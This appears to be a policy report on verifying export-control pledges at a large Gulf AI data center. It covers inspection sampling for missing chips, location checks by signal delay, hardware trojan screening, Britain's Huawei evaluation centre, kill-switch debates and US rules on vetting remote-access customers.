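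### How many chips an inspector has to check

Suppose 350 of the 35,000 chips are missing. The inspector picks serial numbers at random from the seller's list and asks to see each chip. Each pick has about a 99 percent chance of landing on a chip that is still there. The chance that 300 picks in a row all do so is 0.99 multiplied by itself 300 times, or about 5 percent. The inspector therefore has a 95 percent chance of finding at least one gap. (The exact calculation multiplies 34,650/35,000 by 34,649/34,999 and so on, because the inspector never picks the same chip twice. It gives 297 checks.)

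| Chips missing out of 35,000 | Checks needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one gap |
|---|---|
| 12,900 (37%, the same share as the gap at Megaspeed) | 7 |
| 3,500 (10%) | 29 |
| 350 (1%) | About 300 |
| 35 (0.1%) | About 2,900 |
| 1 | 33,250 |

The first row suggests that a supplier government with little money for inspections should make short visits to many sites. Seven well-chosen checks would very probably expose a gap as large as the one reported at Megaspeed. The 300-chip inspection suits a site like G42's or Humain's, where the owner has a lot to lose and a large theft would be hard to hide.

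A site with 350 missing chips would pass 300 checks only one time in 20. If only 35 chips were missing, the same number of checks would have just a 26 percent chance, approximately, of detecting the loss. Ten such visits, two a year for five years, would raise the chance to 95 percent, as long as the chips stayed missing throughout.

A single missing chip should lead to a wider count, but it does not put the operator in breach, since the license allows up to 35. With normal repairs, a sample of 300 will include one or two chips that the operator replaced in the past year, so inspectors should expect some to be missing and ask for the paperwork.

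These figures assume that the inspector chooses chips at random. The inspector has to choose from the seller's list, because an inspector who picks from the chips in the racks can never pick a missing one. The choice also has to stay secret until the inspector is inside the building. The model license gives the operator two days' notice of a visit, which is acceptable if the operator does not learn which chips the inspector will ask for.

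Choosing chips for convenience can also make a sample unreliable. The site has about 486 racks of 72 chips, and an inspector might prefer to check every chip in four racks (288 chips) rather than walk to 300 different places. If the 350 missing chips all came from five racks, the four checked racks would include one of those five only about 4 percent of the time. Picking one chip at random from each rack's list works better. It takes 486 checks and has at least a 99 percent chance of finding a missing chip, whether the missing chips came from five racks or from hundreds.

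The figure of 300 checks is also correct only if a check always exposes a substitute. If a check exposes only half of all substitutes, the inspector needs about 600. Even that is optimistic, because it treats the checks as independent. A substitute good enough to pass once will probably pass every time, so an inspector could check all 35,000 chips and find no substitutes. Avellar and Grunewald suggest checking serial numbers first and confirming with a signed reply from a chip that is running. At the 35,000-chip site, it would be sensible to request a signed reply from every chip in the sample, since 300 replies take little time once the inspector is there.

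One cheaper alternative to visiting in person is a live video tour, in which the inspector, without travelling, tells staff where to point the camera and which servers to open. Avellar and Grunewald rate it below a visit because AI can now generate convincing video in real time. They recommend giving unpredictable instructions and using cameras that digitally sign their footage.

BIS could also ask for chips by serial number and give the operator 24 to 48 hours to send them to a nearby US embassy or consulate. The short deadline makes it hard to bring a chip back from another country, and the staff can take their time examining it. Avellar and Grunewald expect these recalls to add only a small fraction to the number of chips that data centers already replace, but that is true only for small samples. To have a 95 percent chance of detecting 350 missing chips within a year, BIS would have to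 recall about 300, nearly twice as many as the site would normally replace. Recalling 30 would give a 26 percent chance, which may be enough to deter an operator that expects more chips from the United States.

All these methods check a list of declared chips at a declared site. Avellar and Grunewald note that international nuclear inspectors in the 1980s relied heavily on visits to declared facilities and missed Iraq's secret weapons program. Chip checks could similarly miss a delivery that was never listed, so the seller has to report its shipments directly to BIS.

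### Measuring distance by signal delay

Between visits, an inspector can use the speed of light. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends a random number to the chip, which signs it and sends it back. The landmark measures how long this takes. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) gives the formula for the greatest possible distance:

distance = ½ × round-trip time × κ × speed of light

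Here κ is the signal's speed as a fraction of the speed of light. Light travels about 300 km in a millisecond, so a 10-millisecond round trip puts the chip at most 1,500 km away. Signals in optical fiber travel at about two-thirds of that speed, which lowers the limit to 1,000 km. The chip is usually much closer than the limit, because cables take detours and the chip needs time to sign. The 1,000 km limit holds only if the signal travels through fiber all the way. Radio signals in air move at almost the full speed of light, so a cautious inspector would use 1,500 km.

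For a landmark in Abu Dhabi, either limit is enough to rule out China, whose nearest border is about 2,400 km away. Iran, where US rules also forbid the chips, is still possible because its coast is only about 230 km from the city. Ruling out Iran would require a round trip of about 1.5 milliseconds or less. Showing that a chip is in the building named in the license, rather than another across town, would require a far shorter one. A landmark inside the data center could show this, provided the operator does not control it.

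No signal can travel faster than light, so a short delay shows that the chip is near. A long delay is inconclusive, because the network may be busy or the operator may have slowed the reply. A license should therefore require the operator to produce short delays. If a chip has not produced one for, say, a week, the inspector adds it to the list for the next visit.

A short delay shows only that whatever holds the chip's key is nearby. If someone extracted the key, another machine could respond in the chip's place. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) argues that stronger physical protection of the key would make location checks much more trustworthy than they are on existing chips. The landmark must also be trustworthy, because whoever controls it can falsify the measurement.

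With several landmarks, an inspector can draw a circle around each and find the area where the circles overlap. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a refinement that uses past delays from each landmark to estimate the most likely location. This gives a smaller area, but it assumes that the network behaves as it did before, and an unusually fast private connection could make the estimate wrong. Circles based only on the speed of light do not have this weakness. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calls the precision of the whole approach relatively low.

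The published tests support that description. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates* reports a trial with 167 landmarks from a public internet measurement network. It placed an older Nvidia chip, the V100, within 270 km of its declared site and rejected all 11 decoys. It placed a B200, from the Blackwell generation, within 44 km. Landmarks were denser around the B200, which explains much of the difference. The trial also guarded against a nearby machine answering for a distant chip, and did so without relying on a built-in key. Tiny timing differences between the parts of a chip form a pattern that varies from chip to chip. The reply had to match the pattern recorded earlier for that chip, which a stand-in could not reproduce.

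Measuring signal delay is cheap compared with inspections. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of less than $1 million to develop the chip software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run the landmarks. But the method works only once a chip is installed, switched on and connected. If a server is stolen from a warehouse, the first sign may come months later, when its chips have still not responded. An operator should therefore have a deadline for installing each delivery. Checking a chip's location also doesn't show who is using it over a network.

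### What Nvidia has deployed by late 2026

Nvidia's monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence, became generally available in May 2026. The customer installs a small program on each server, which collects data on temperature, power use, errors and configuration. The chip also signs a statement about itself, and Nvidia's own service checks the signature and returns a pass or a fail. Nvidia says these checks run daily or on request. They work on Blackwell chips and the newer Vera Rubin generation, but not on the Hopper generation, which includes the H100. They would therefore cover the GB300s at the 35,000-chip site.

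On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced an expansion of its export compliance programs. It will require neoclouds (cloud companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. Customers will use it to verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits, and Nvidia will continue its own visits to customers after delivery, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony*. G42's cloud company, Core42, seems to be a neocloud.

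It is less clear how the service determines location. Nvidia's description from May covers identity and configuration but does not mention signal delay. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the service uses both server data and communication delays. This is plausible, because Nvidia had earlier confirmed that it was developing a method based on delays to its own servers, starting with Blackwell chips. Researchers had already built a rough prototype for the H100. But Nvidia has not published accuracy figures or error rates, so outsiders cannot tell whether the service can distinguish Abu Dhabi from Dubai, or only the Gulf from China.

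The service covers more than 100,000 chips, about three times the number at the example site. Even if all of them were Blackwells, they would make up only about one percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI's figures imply was about 22 million H100-equivalents. Nvidia has not disclosed how it will enforce the new requirement or what the penalties are, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

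Customers may adopt Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool anyway if it helps them get chips. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that an executive at an American server company with a hub in Malaysia said the company would gladly promise to install the tool if that would win approval for its customers. The executive also worried that the new US rules would slow business with honest buyers.

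If every chip at the 35,000-chip site sent a signed reply each day, inspectors would no longer need a sample of 300 to learn whether one percent of the chips were missing, because those chips would have stopped replying. Inspectors could check the chips that had stopped replying, along with a smaller random sample to confirm that the other replies come from chips in the building. This depends on who receives the data. The operator can download a report from Fleet Intelligence and give it to BIS, but then the evidence passes through the party that made the pledge. BIS should get the results directly from Nvidia, and the license should require the operator to explain any long gap in a chip's replies.

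### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon require something similar. The Chip Security Act, a bipartisan bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved unanimously in March 2026, would make the Commerce Department require location verification for exported advanced AI chips. Chipmakers would also have to report credible information about diversion, and the department would study further safeguards against theft and misuse, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

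The committee's version called for techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day the bill becomes law. Measuring signal delay would probably qualify. Nvidia now requires customers to use its own tracking tool, which weakens the earlier argument by Nvidia and other companies in an industry group that chip tracking was untested and might not be feasible.

By November, the Senate had included the bill in its version of the annual defense authorization act, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). On December 3, Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval the bill needed to enter the final package. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* cites people familiar with the talks who said the bill had changed very little. Neither chamber had voted on the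 final package by December 5, and Yeni Şafak's *Hegseth urges Congress to approve $1.5 trillion defense budget* describes continuing disputes over other parts of it, including military cooperation with Israel. Congress has passed a defense authorization act every year for more than half a century, so the bill will probably become law.

As Eastland describes the final version, exported chips would need "a location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism" that can prevent diversion. Location tracking by signal delay gives the supplier government evidence that the operator cannot easily fake. Inventory monitoring would be nearly as good if it meant daily signed replies from every chip, but it could also mean just a spreadsheet that the operator fills in. The Commerce Department would have to decide which of these is enough.

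## Screening hardware for backdoors

Even if an inspector finds all 35,000 chips in their racks and each one returns a valid signed reply, an outsider may still be able to get into the site through a backdoor. G42 and Humain have responded to this worry mainly with promises about whose equipment they buy. A pledge of "no backdoors" is much broader and involves three questions, each of which requires different evidence from an inspection.

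Screening for backdoors includes checking whether anyone altered the hardware on its way from the designer to the server rack. Someone at the chip factory could change the circuits, and someone in a warehouse could install modified firmware, the low-level software that starts a device and controls its basic functions.

Other equipment in the building could also let an outsider in. Each server has a management controller, a small separate computer that lets administrators restart the server or reinstall its software remotely, even when the main processor is off. Nvidia's standard 72-chip rack holds 18 server trays and nine switch trays, so the site has about 8,700 server trays and 4,400 switch trays, not counting the rest of the network.

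Screening a chip for backdoors includes checking whether its own designer kept a hidden means of control. *Hardware Trojan Detection using Graph Neural Networks* (2022) notes that a rogue employee can add malicious functions at any stage of a chip's design. It also cites a 2012 case in which researchers found an undocumented way to extract secret keys from a chip used in military equipment. This may have been a feature left over from factory testing rather than a spying tool, but a spy could have used it just as well.

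An operator can honestly promise to look for tampering and choose its suppliers carefully, but it cannot promise much about the inside of a chip that another company designed. This limit matters little for the United States, because Nvidia is an American company that US officials can question directly. It matters more for the UAE or Saudi Arabia, because Nvidia is foreign to them.

### From parts lists to electrical tests

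The table lists the main methods from cheapest to most expensive.

| Method | Alteration on the way | Access through other equipment | Hidden control by the chip's designer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts list and supplier exclusions | No | Rules out suppliers that officials already distrust | No |
| Signed firmware and measured start-up | Modified firmware | Modified firmware, on devices with these features | No |
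| Device attestation | Modified firmware and substituted chips | Only where each device has its own attestation | No |
| Electrical testing | Some changes to circuits | Some changes to circuits | Unlikely |
| Imaging against the design | Most changes to circuits | Most changes to circuits, with that maker's design files | Only if someone also reviews the design |

The operator provides a parts list with the maker and model of every device in the building, including power and cooling controllers. The supplier government can then exclude some makers, as BIS planned to do with Chinese equipment under its repealed data center program. An inspector can open a few trays and compare them with the list. This is worth doing, but the brand on a switch does not show who made its components or wrote its firmware. An approved supplier can also make mistakes that let an intruder in. The list is more useful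 if it includes each device's firmware version, which the inspector needs for the next checks.

With signed firmware, the manufacturer adds a digital signature to each version it releases, and the device runs only signed versions. Measured start-up records which software ran. Before each piece of software starts, the previous piece computes its fingerprint, a short number that changes if anyone alters even one character of the code, and the device stores the fingerprint where later software cannot erase it. Together, these features make it hard to load modified firmware in a warehouse without leaving a trace. They don't help if an attacker has stolen the manufacturer's signing key, or if the device accepts an old signed version with a known flaw. The fingerprints also reveal tampering only if someone compares them with the correct values.

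Attestation lets an outsider compare the fingerprints of a chip's firmware with the correct values. Each of Nvidia's newer chips provides a signed statement that includes these fingerprints. Nvidia creates a list of correct values each time it builds a new firmware version, and its free verification service checks the fingerprints against that list.

A pass is good evidence that the chip runs the firmware Nvidia released, but it doesn't show what Nvidia put in that firmware, because Nvidia also supplied the values used to check it. A pass also covers only the AI chip, not the management controller beside it or the switch above it. The site's license should therefore require the same kind of signed report from the server builder and the switch maker, for every device that can produce one.

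None of these checks examines the circuits themselves. The cheapest way to do that is electrical testing, in which engineers feed the chip many inputs and check that it gives the right outputs. They can also measure side effects, such as power use, and compare them with those of a chip they know to be good. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) recommends such tests as a routine step because they are cheap compared with imaging and leave the chip intact. But the paper warns that a hidden circuit with a rare enough trigger can stay inactive throughout any realistic test. If the trigger is one particular 64-bit number, a tester who tries a billion numbers a second would need up to 585 years to find it.

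If the factory itself is suspect, engineers have no trusted chip to compare others against, because every chip it made is suspect too, as *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2022) points out. Designers can add circuits to a chip to detect changes, but *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) notes that a malicious factory could disable those as well.

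### Imaging a chip against its design

The strongest method is to photograph the chip's circuits and compare them with the design. The best public test of this method is a 2023 study by Endres Puschner and colleagues. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* describes how they did it.

One member of the team, Thorben Moos, had designed several chips for his doctorate and had a factory make them, so the team had both the chips and the design files. The chips came from four manufacturing generations: 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometers, where smaller numbers mean newer and denser chips. The researchers could not alter finished chips, so Moos altered the design files, which produced the same kind of mismatch between chip and design. His colleagues then looked for the differences without knowing what or where they were.

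The team ground and etched the chips until the lowest layers were visible, then took several thousand pictures with an electron microscope. Software aligned the pictures with the design and compared the two one standard cell at a time. Standard cells are the small ready-made circuits that designers assemble into a chip. The team found 37 of the 40 changes. The three it missed were all on the 28-nanometer chip, where a speck of dust can hide a whole row of cells. The software also raised about 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million cells.

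Dorschel and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the original study, reanalyzed the same pictures in 2026. They reduced each cell to the positions of its vias, the vertical connections that show up as bright dots. They then combined 50 examples of each type of cell into a reference free of dust and blur. Their software flags a cell when it fits another type better than the type named in the design. They tested it on the 24 changes in which Moos had swapped one cell for another, six on each chip.

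| Chip generation | Swaps found in 2023 | False alarms in 2023 | Swaps found in 2026 | False alarms in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 6 of 6 | 136 | 6 of 6 | 30 |
| 65 nm | 6 of 6 | 6 | 6 of 6 | More than 5,000 |
| 40 nm | 6 of 6 | 11 | 6 of 6 | 16 |
| 28 nm | 3 of 6 | 343 | 6 of 6 | 91 |

The new method missed nothing, and it did best where the old one had done worst. The exception was the 65-nanometer chip, where bright spots in the pictures looked like vias. The two methods make different mistakes, so Dorschel and colleagues suggest using both. Even the 28-nanometer chip needed only about a day of computing on a laptop, plus a few hours of human review. Most of the expense is in preparing and photographing the chip.

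These results are encouraging for small, older chips, but inspecting an AI chip is a much larger job. The 2023 team inspected an area of only about two square millimeters, according to Help Net Security's *How to combat hardware Trojans by detecting microchip manipulations*. A Blackwell chip has roughly 1,600 square millimeters of silicon and 208 billion transistors, and is made with a far denser manufacturing process. The 2023 software raised about one false alarm per 3,000 cells. If a Blackwell had a billion cells, which is probably too low, the same rate would leave more than 300,000 false alarms for people to check.

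Dorschel and colleagues also expect cells to become harder to tell apart as they shrink. Some cells with different functions already look the same in such pictures, though designers can leave those cells out with almost no effect on the chip's size, speed or power use.

### Why imaging cannot clear a whole site

Imaging destroys the chip because inspectors have to grind away material to reach the buried circuits that matter. Gentler techniques exist, but X-ray imaging at this level of detail has so far needed a particle accelerator, and infrared imaging is not sharp enough. Inspectors also need the design files to know which circuits should be there. Those files are among Nvidia's most valuable secrets. A US government laboratory might be allowed to use them under strict terms, but a Gulf government almost certainly would not.

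An inspector at the 35,000-chip site would need to examine about 300 chips to be fairly sure of catching a change to one percent of them, the same number as when checking for missing chips. Unlike checking serial numbers, imaging destroys the chips it examines. At an illustrative $50,000 per chip, the site would lose $15 million of hardware, plus the cost of the microscope work.

An attacker could also alter far fewer than one percent of the chips. *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* describes how a factory could put a hidden circuit into only part of a batch, so that destructive tests on a few samples would probably miss it. If only ten of the site's chips had the circuit, imaging 300 chips would have about an 8 percent chance of finding any of them. Raising that chance to 95 percent would mean destroying about 9,000 chips, a quarter of the site's total.

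Imaging chips site by site makes little sense, because altered circuits from the factory would put data centers in Texas at risk as well as those in Abu Dhabi. One testing program at the source could serve every buyer. Nvidia or a government laboratory could image a few randomly chosen chips from each production batch. Attestation could then help confirm that the chips in the racks are the ones that left the factory. The program would still miss a change to a handful of chips, but it would make a large-scale change risky for the attacker.

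Preventing backdoors is cheaper still. Dorschel and colleagues put procedural controls first, such as protecting the design files on their way to the factory and logging every change to them. Designers can also lay out a chip to leave less room for hidden circuits, with mixed results so far. *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* reports an exercise with 7-nanometer designs in which 23 designers, in four teams, tried to harden layouts against three attackers. Even the best layouts still had some weaknesses.

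Both Bochum studies assume that the design was clean when it left the designer. If the designer put in a backdoor, the chip will match its design and imaging will not reveal the problem. This limit matters most to importers. Finding such a backdoor would require reviewing the design itself, and probably the firmware too. The closest precedent for that kind of access comes from telecommunications.

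### Britain's access to Huawei's code

In November 2010, Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, England, under an arrangement with the British government. Huawei's equipment already ran parts of the country's phone and broadband networks, and the government wanted to know what risks this posed. Huawei owned the center, but its analysts had to hold the security clearance that Britain requires of its intelligence officers. Huawei gave them its hardware and source code (the human-readable form of its software) to examine.

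Few governments have had as much access to a foreign vendor's products as Britain had to Huawei's. From 2014, a board that included officials, telecom companies and a senior Huawei executive oversaw the screening. The head of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of Britain's signals intelligence agency, chaired the board. The accountants Ernst & Young checked each year that Huawei's headquarters was not interfering.

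The HCSEC Oversight Board grew less confident as it learned more. Its *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2016 Annual Report* (2016) advised that the center's work had sufficiently mitigated any risks to national security. Two years later, its *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2017 Annual Report*, which covers 2017–18, offered "only limited assurance" of that. The board attributed the change to problems that the scheme had exposed by working properly. It gave limited assurance again in 2019 and, according to Digital Watch's *UK Huawei Oversight Board issues annual report*, in 2020.

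The analysts found mostly bad engineering. Li and Soo reported in the South China Morning Post that the 2019 assessment described serious defects but did not blame them on interference by the Chinese state. That offers limited reassurance, because an intruder can use an accidental flaw as easily as a deliberate one, and a vendor that wanted a deniable backdoor could leave a bug unfixed. A pledge of "no backdoors" is about intent, which an inspector can seldom establish from code.

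The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021) shows how much work screening can take. The center had 39 staff and produced 30 reports in 2020, a year disrupted by the pandemic. Twenty-four examined a single product, and five looked at how a British operator had deployed several products together. Huawei fixed every vulnerability the center reported that year, but the board saw "no overall improvement" in 2020 toward the quality of engineering and security that the NCSC expected.

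Repairs to Huawei equipment in British networks took years. A very large number of its circuit boards ran an old operating system whose outside supplier was ending regular support. The oversight board had called for an upgrade path in 2018. By the end of 2020, Huawei and the network operators had upgraded or replaced 52 percent of the affected circuit boards, another 23 percent had reached the end of their supported life, and a quarter still needed work.

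Reading source code is useful only if the same code runs in the equipment. To check this, analysts have to rebuild the software from the source and explain any difference from the version the vendor ships. In 2020, a decade after the center opened, Huawei had met that standard for eight product versions, and it promised to meet it for all network products it sold in Britain from December of that year. A government negotiating access to firmware should ask at the start for source code that can be checked this way.

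The arrangement also depended on outside events. In May 2020 the United States tightened its controls on technology for Huawei. The NCSC feared that it and the center could no longer provide enough assurance for some products, and advised British operators to stop buying them. That July, the government decided to remove Huawei from Britain's 5G networks by 2027.

Britain's analysts found critical flaws in Huawei's equipment that attackers might otherwise have found first, and their work gave ministers evidence for deciding what to do about the company. But ten years of access did not let the board certify that the equipment was safe. A similar center for the 35,000-chip site could probably find and fix many weaknesses in the switches and management controllers, but it would be unwise to expect it to certify that they are safe.

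### China's questions about the H20

China raised this problem as an importer in 2025. On July 31, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market to comply with US export rules. The Trump administration had let sales resume about two weeks earlier. *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang hauled before China’s cyber cops* (Tang, 2025) reports that the regulator told Nvidia to explain the chip's "backdoor safety risks" and hand over relevant material. Yicai's *China's Cyberspace Watchdog Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Security Risks* (2025) describes the material as "proof".

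The regulator published little evidence for its case. It cited unnamed American AI experts, who had supposedly revealed that Nvidia had mature technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely. It also cited US lawmakers who wanted tracking in exported chips, though the Chip Security Act, introduced that May, was still only a proposal. Nvidia replied that its chips have no backdoors "that would give anyone a remote way to access or control them."

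Nvidia probably could not have proved that the H20 had no backdoor. Signed firmware and attestation would have shown that the chip ran Nvidia's own code, but the regulator said it distrusted that code. Chinese engineers could have imaged the chip, but they would have needed the design files to interpret the images, and Nvidia had every reason to withhold those. Even with the files, they would have had to search a design of many billions of transistors for a function that might not exist. Nvidia's own answer was weak evidence, because a dishonest company would have given much the same one.

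The regulator may have had other motives, such as steering buyers toward Chinese chips or gaining leverage in trade talks. But a host government in the Gulf that asked the same question in good faith would face the same obstacles. It would have to rely mainly on Nvidia's commercial interest in not getting caught, since the company could lose customers around the world if anyone discovered even one deliberate backdoor.

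The United States has meanwhile approved the sale of about 880,000 less advanced chips, including Nvidia's H200, to Chinese buyers. The figure comes from records that a House committee released, according to The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology* (2026).

### Are location checks and remote shut-off backdoors?

Caixin's *CX Briefing* (2025) explains that the regulator treated tracking and remote shutdown as backdoors in themselves. If that is right, the supplier government is making incompatible demands by asking for hardware that reports its location and has no backdoors.

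Nvidia makes a related argument against remote shut-off in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. It argues that a built-in kill switch would be a permanent flaw that hackers could exploit and owners could not remove. Its main example is the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that the US National Security Agency promoted in 1993. The chip gave the government a way to read encrypted messages, and researchers soon found basic flaws in it. Nvidia also argues that customers distrust a product simply because such access exists.

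Supporters of built-in controls compare them to the features that let people find or remotely erase a lost phone. Millions of people have these features on their phones and do not think of them as backdoors. Nvidia answers that phone owners choose to use these features and control them, whereas someone else would control a kill switch.

The software that runs a location check on each server is a more serious security concern than the check itself. A check that the maker has openly documented is not hidden, as a backdoor is, and it gives an outsider very little control. Someone who hijacked it would learn roughly where a data center is, which is rarely a secret. But an attacker who could tamper with the software's updates might get into thousands of machines. Nvidia has published the code of its monitoring program and says the program only reads data and cannot change a server's settings.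 The operator can review each update before installing it.

Remote shut-off is different because it gives an outsider control even when everyone knows about it. Whoever held or stole the key could stop all 35,000 chips at once. Supporters' best argument is that a shut-off would make stolen chips worthless, while a location check can only report the theft. That is a real advantage against smugglers, but it matters less at a state-backed site that wants more chips, because the supplier government can already withhold the next delivery. A host government would also have to accept that Washington could switch off computing used by its hospitals or ministries in a dispute over something else. The final version of the Chip Security Act does not appear to require a shut-off.

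In arguing against kill switches, Nvidia distinguished them from software that is optional and under the user's control. That distinction has become harder to maintain. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* described the company's location software as opt-in. The software is still not a hidden switch in the hardware, but TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Makes GPU Location Checks Mandatory for Non-US AI Cloud Providers* reports that it is now mandatory for neoclouds outside the United States.

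The conflict mostly disappears if the pledge is about disclosure. For the 35,000-chip site, Nvidia, the server builder and the switch maker could each list every function that lets anyone outside the building locate, monitor, update or stop their devices. Each would state that it knows of no others and would report any new one before releasing it. An undisclosed function would then be a breach, whether its maker called it a backdoor, a diagnostic tool or a mistake. The operator would promise to do things it can deliver, which are to buy only listed equipment, run attestation daily and let inspectors open the trays they choose.

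## Vetting the customers

Suppose an inspector has found all 35,000 chips in their racks, and no device in the building has an undisclosed function. A company in Shenzhen that is barred from buying any of those chips could still be training a model on several hundred of them through a rental contract signed by a firm in Singapore. The operator would have to vet its customers to find out.

For years, US law gave operators little reason to vet their customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that renting out computing capacity fell outside its rules, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). After BIS restricted sales of advanced chips to China, demand for them grew in Southeast Asia, where new data centers rented computing power to Chinese companies, as National Law Review's *BIS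 Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes.

The US government had tried before to make cloud companies vet their customers. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud providers to run a written customer identification program, much like a bank's. They and their foreign resellers would also have had to report foreigners training large AI models that could help with cyberattacks, according to the National Law Review. The proposal appears never to have taken effect. A year later, BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), which the agency never enforced, warned cloud companies that they could be abetting an illegal export if they helped train the most powerful models for customers from outside a group of close allies.

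The BIS rule "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors", published on November 19, 2026, covers foreign data centers with controlled American chips, whoever runs them. It does not cover data centers in the United States, because chips there have never been exported. A Chinese company that an operator in Abu Dhabi turns away could therefore try to rent the same kind of chips in Texas. The 2024 proposal would at least have required the Texas provider to identify the company.

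### Where the threshold falls

Under the new rule, a supplier needs a license to send advanced chips to a data center if it knows that the center gives restricted companies access to more than 12,000,000 "aggregate TPP". A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists 24 embargoed countries. China is the main target, but the list also includes Iraq, Lebanon, Syria and Yemen, whose businesses might well want to use a data center in the Gulf.

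Aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPP of all the chips involved. An H100 has a TPP of about 16,000, so the threshold is 12,000,000 ÷ 16,000, or 750 H100s. National Law Review estimates the TPP of the chip in Nvidia's GB300 racks at 54,000, which gives a threshold of about 222 chips. That is just over three of the site's 486 racks, or 0.6 percent of its 35,000 chips. The threshold would be 300 chips, or 0.9 percent, at a TPP of 40,000, the more cautious figure used to calculate the site's minimum total of 1.4 billion.

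WilmerHale calls this notably low, because the AI diffusion rule would have let a company buy more than twice as much computing power in a year without a license. Still, 222 GB300s running all year supply about 1.9 million chip-hours, which is a useful amount.

A smaller data center may also come under an older control. BIS now says that its October 2023 restrictions have always applied when a restricted company is a data center's main remote user, with more than half of its computing power. If a Chinese company rents 240 of a data center's 400 H100s, it has only about 3.8 million TPP, but that is 60 percent of the total, so the chips would have needed a license. At the 35,000-chip site, a customer would pass the 12,000,000 threshold long before it reached half of the computing power.

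### Checking one customer

The procedure resembles what banks do to prevent money laundering. Moody's *KYC in context* traces most national banking rules to a recommendation by the Financial Action Task Force, the intergovernmental body that sets standards in this field. Under that recommendation, a bank verifies the identity of its customers and of the people who ultimately own them, keeps monitoring them, and examines higher-risk customers more closely. A data center also has to measure how much computing power each customer gets.

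If a software company in Singapore asks to rent 150 of the site's chips, the operator first establishes the company's identity. It looks up the company's directors, address and date of registration in the official registry, because the company could have forged any papers it sends. It also finds out who will pay and who will hold the login credentials. At an illustrative price of $4 per chip-hour, 150 chips cost about $5.3 million a year. If the company is new and has six employees and no product, it should be able to explain where that money comes from.

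The operator then traces ownership to the ultimate parent, the company at the top of the chain. Suppose a holding company in Dubai owns 60 percent of the applicant, and a company in Hangzhou owns the holding company. The applicant is a restricted company, even though it and its direct owner both have addresses outside China.

Ownership is harder to judge when no one has a majority. If one Chinese firm owned 30 percent of the applicant and another owned 25 percent, the applicant might have no Chinese parent in the ordinary sense. But BIS expects the data center's checks to cover direct and indirect "ownership or control" by anyone in a restricted country, and Holland & Knight thinks this may broaden the meaning of "ultimate parent". BIS wants to stop companies from using restructurings and spinoffs to escape the rule, according to Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote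 Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The operator should therefore record both holdings and ask whether the two firms act together.

BIS briefly had a clearer ownership test for its blacklists. Foley Hoag's *Understanding BIS's Affiliates Rule And Compliance Implications* (2025) explains that from September 2025, the restrictions on a listed company also applied to any firm at least half owned by one or more listed companies. A firm would have been covered if one listed company owned 30 percent of it and another owned 25 percent. BIS (2025) suspended the test for a year that November, and PolicyRisk's *Three Chinese Chipmakers Lose Their Special U.S. Export Privileges* reports that it has since extended the suspension. The license for the 35,000-chip site could adopt the same test while the suspension lasts.

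The next step is to ask whom the customer serves. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) explains that a company with no Chinese owners can still trigger the rule if it trains AI models for a restricted company, takes part in training them, or merely provides models to one. The operator needs a written description of the work and the names of the main clients. Katten also recommends contract terms that ban resale to restricted companies and let the operator audit, suspend or drop the customer.

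Vetting customers is difficult when the customer is a cloud company. If Microsoft rents 10,000 of the site's chips and resells the computing power to thousands of businesses, the operator cannot see who those businesses are. Microsoft would have to vet them and report the results. The rule has no exception for data centers that American companies run.

The operator then adds up the computing power that the customer and its related companies use. The threshold applies across "linked data centers", meaning sites whose networks let them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as one system. Suppose the Singapore applicant's parent in Hangzhou has another subsidiary that already rents 100 GB300s at a site the operator has linked to this one. With the 150 new chips, the group would have 250, or 13.5 million TPP, which exceeds the threshold even though neither company does so alone.

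The operator can now refuse the applicant, offer it 122 chips to keep the group at 222, or seek a license from BIS. The agency will consider applications case by case, but Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) points out that BIS has not said which factors it will weigh.

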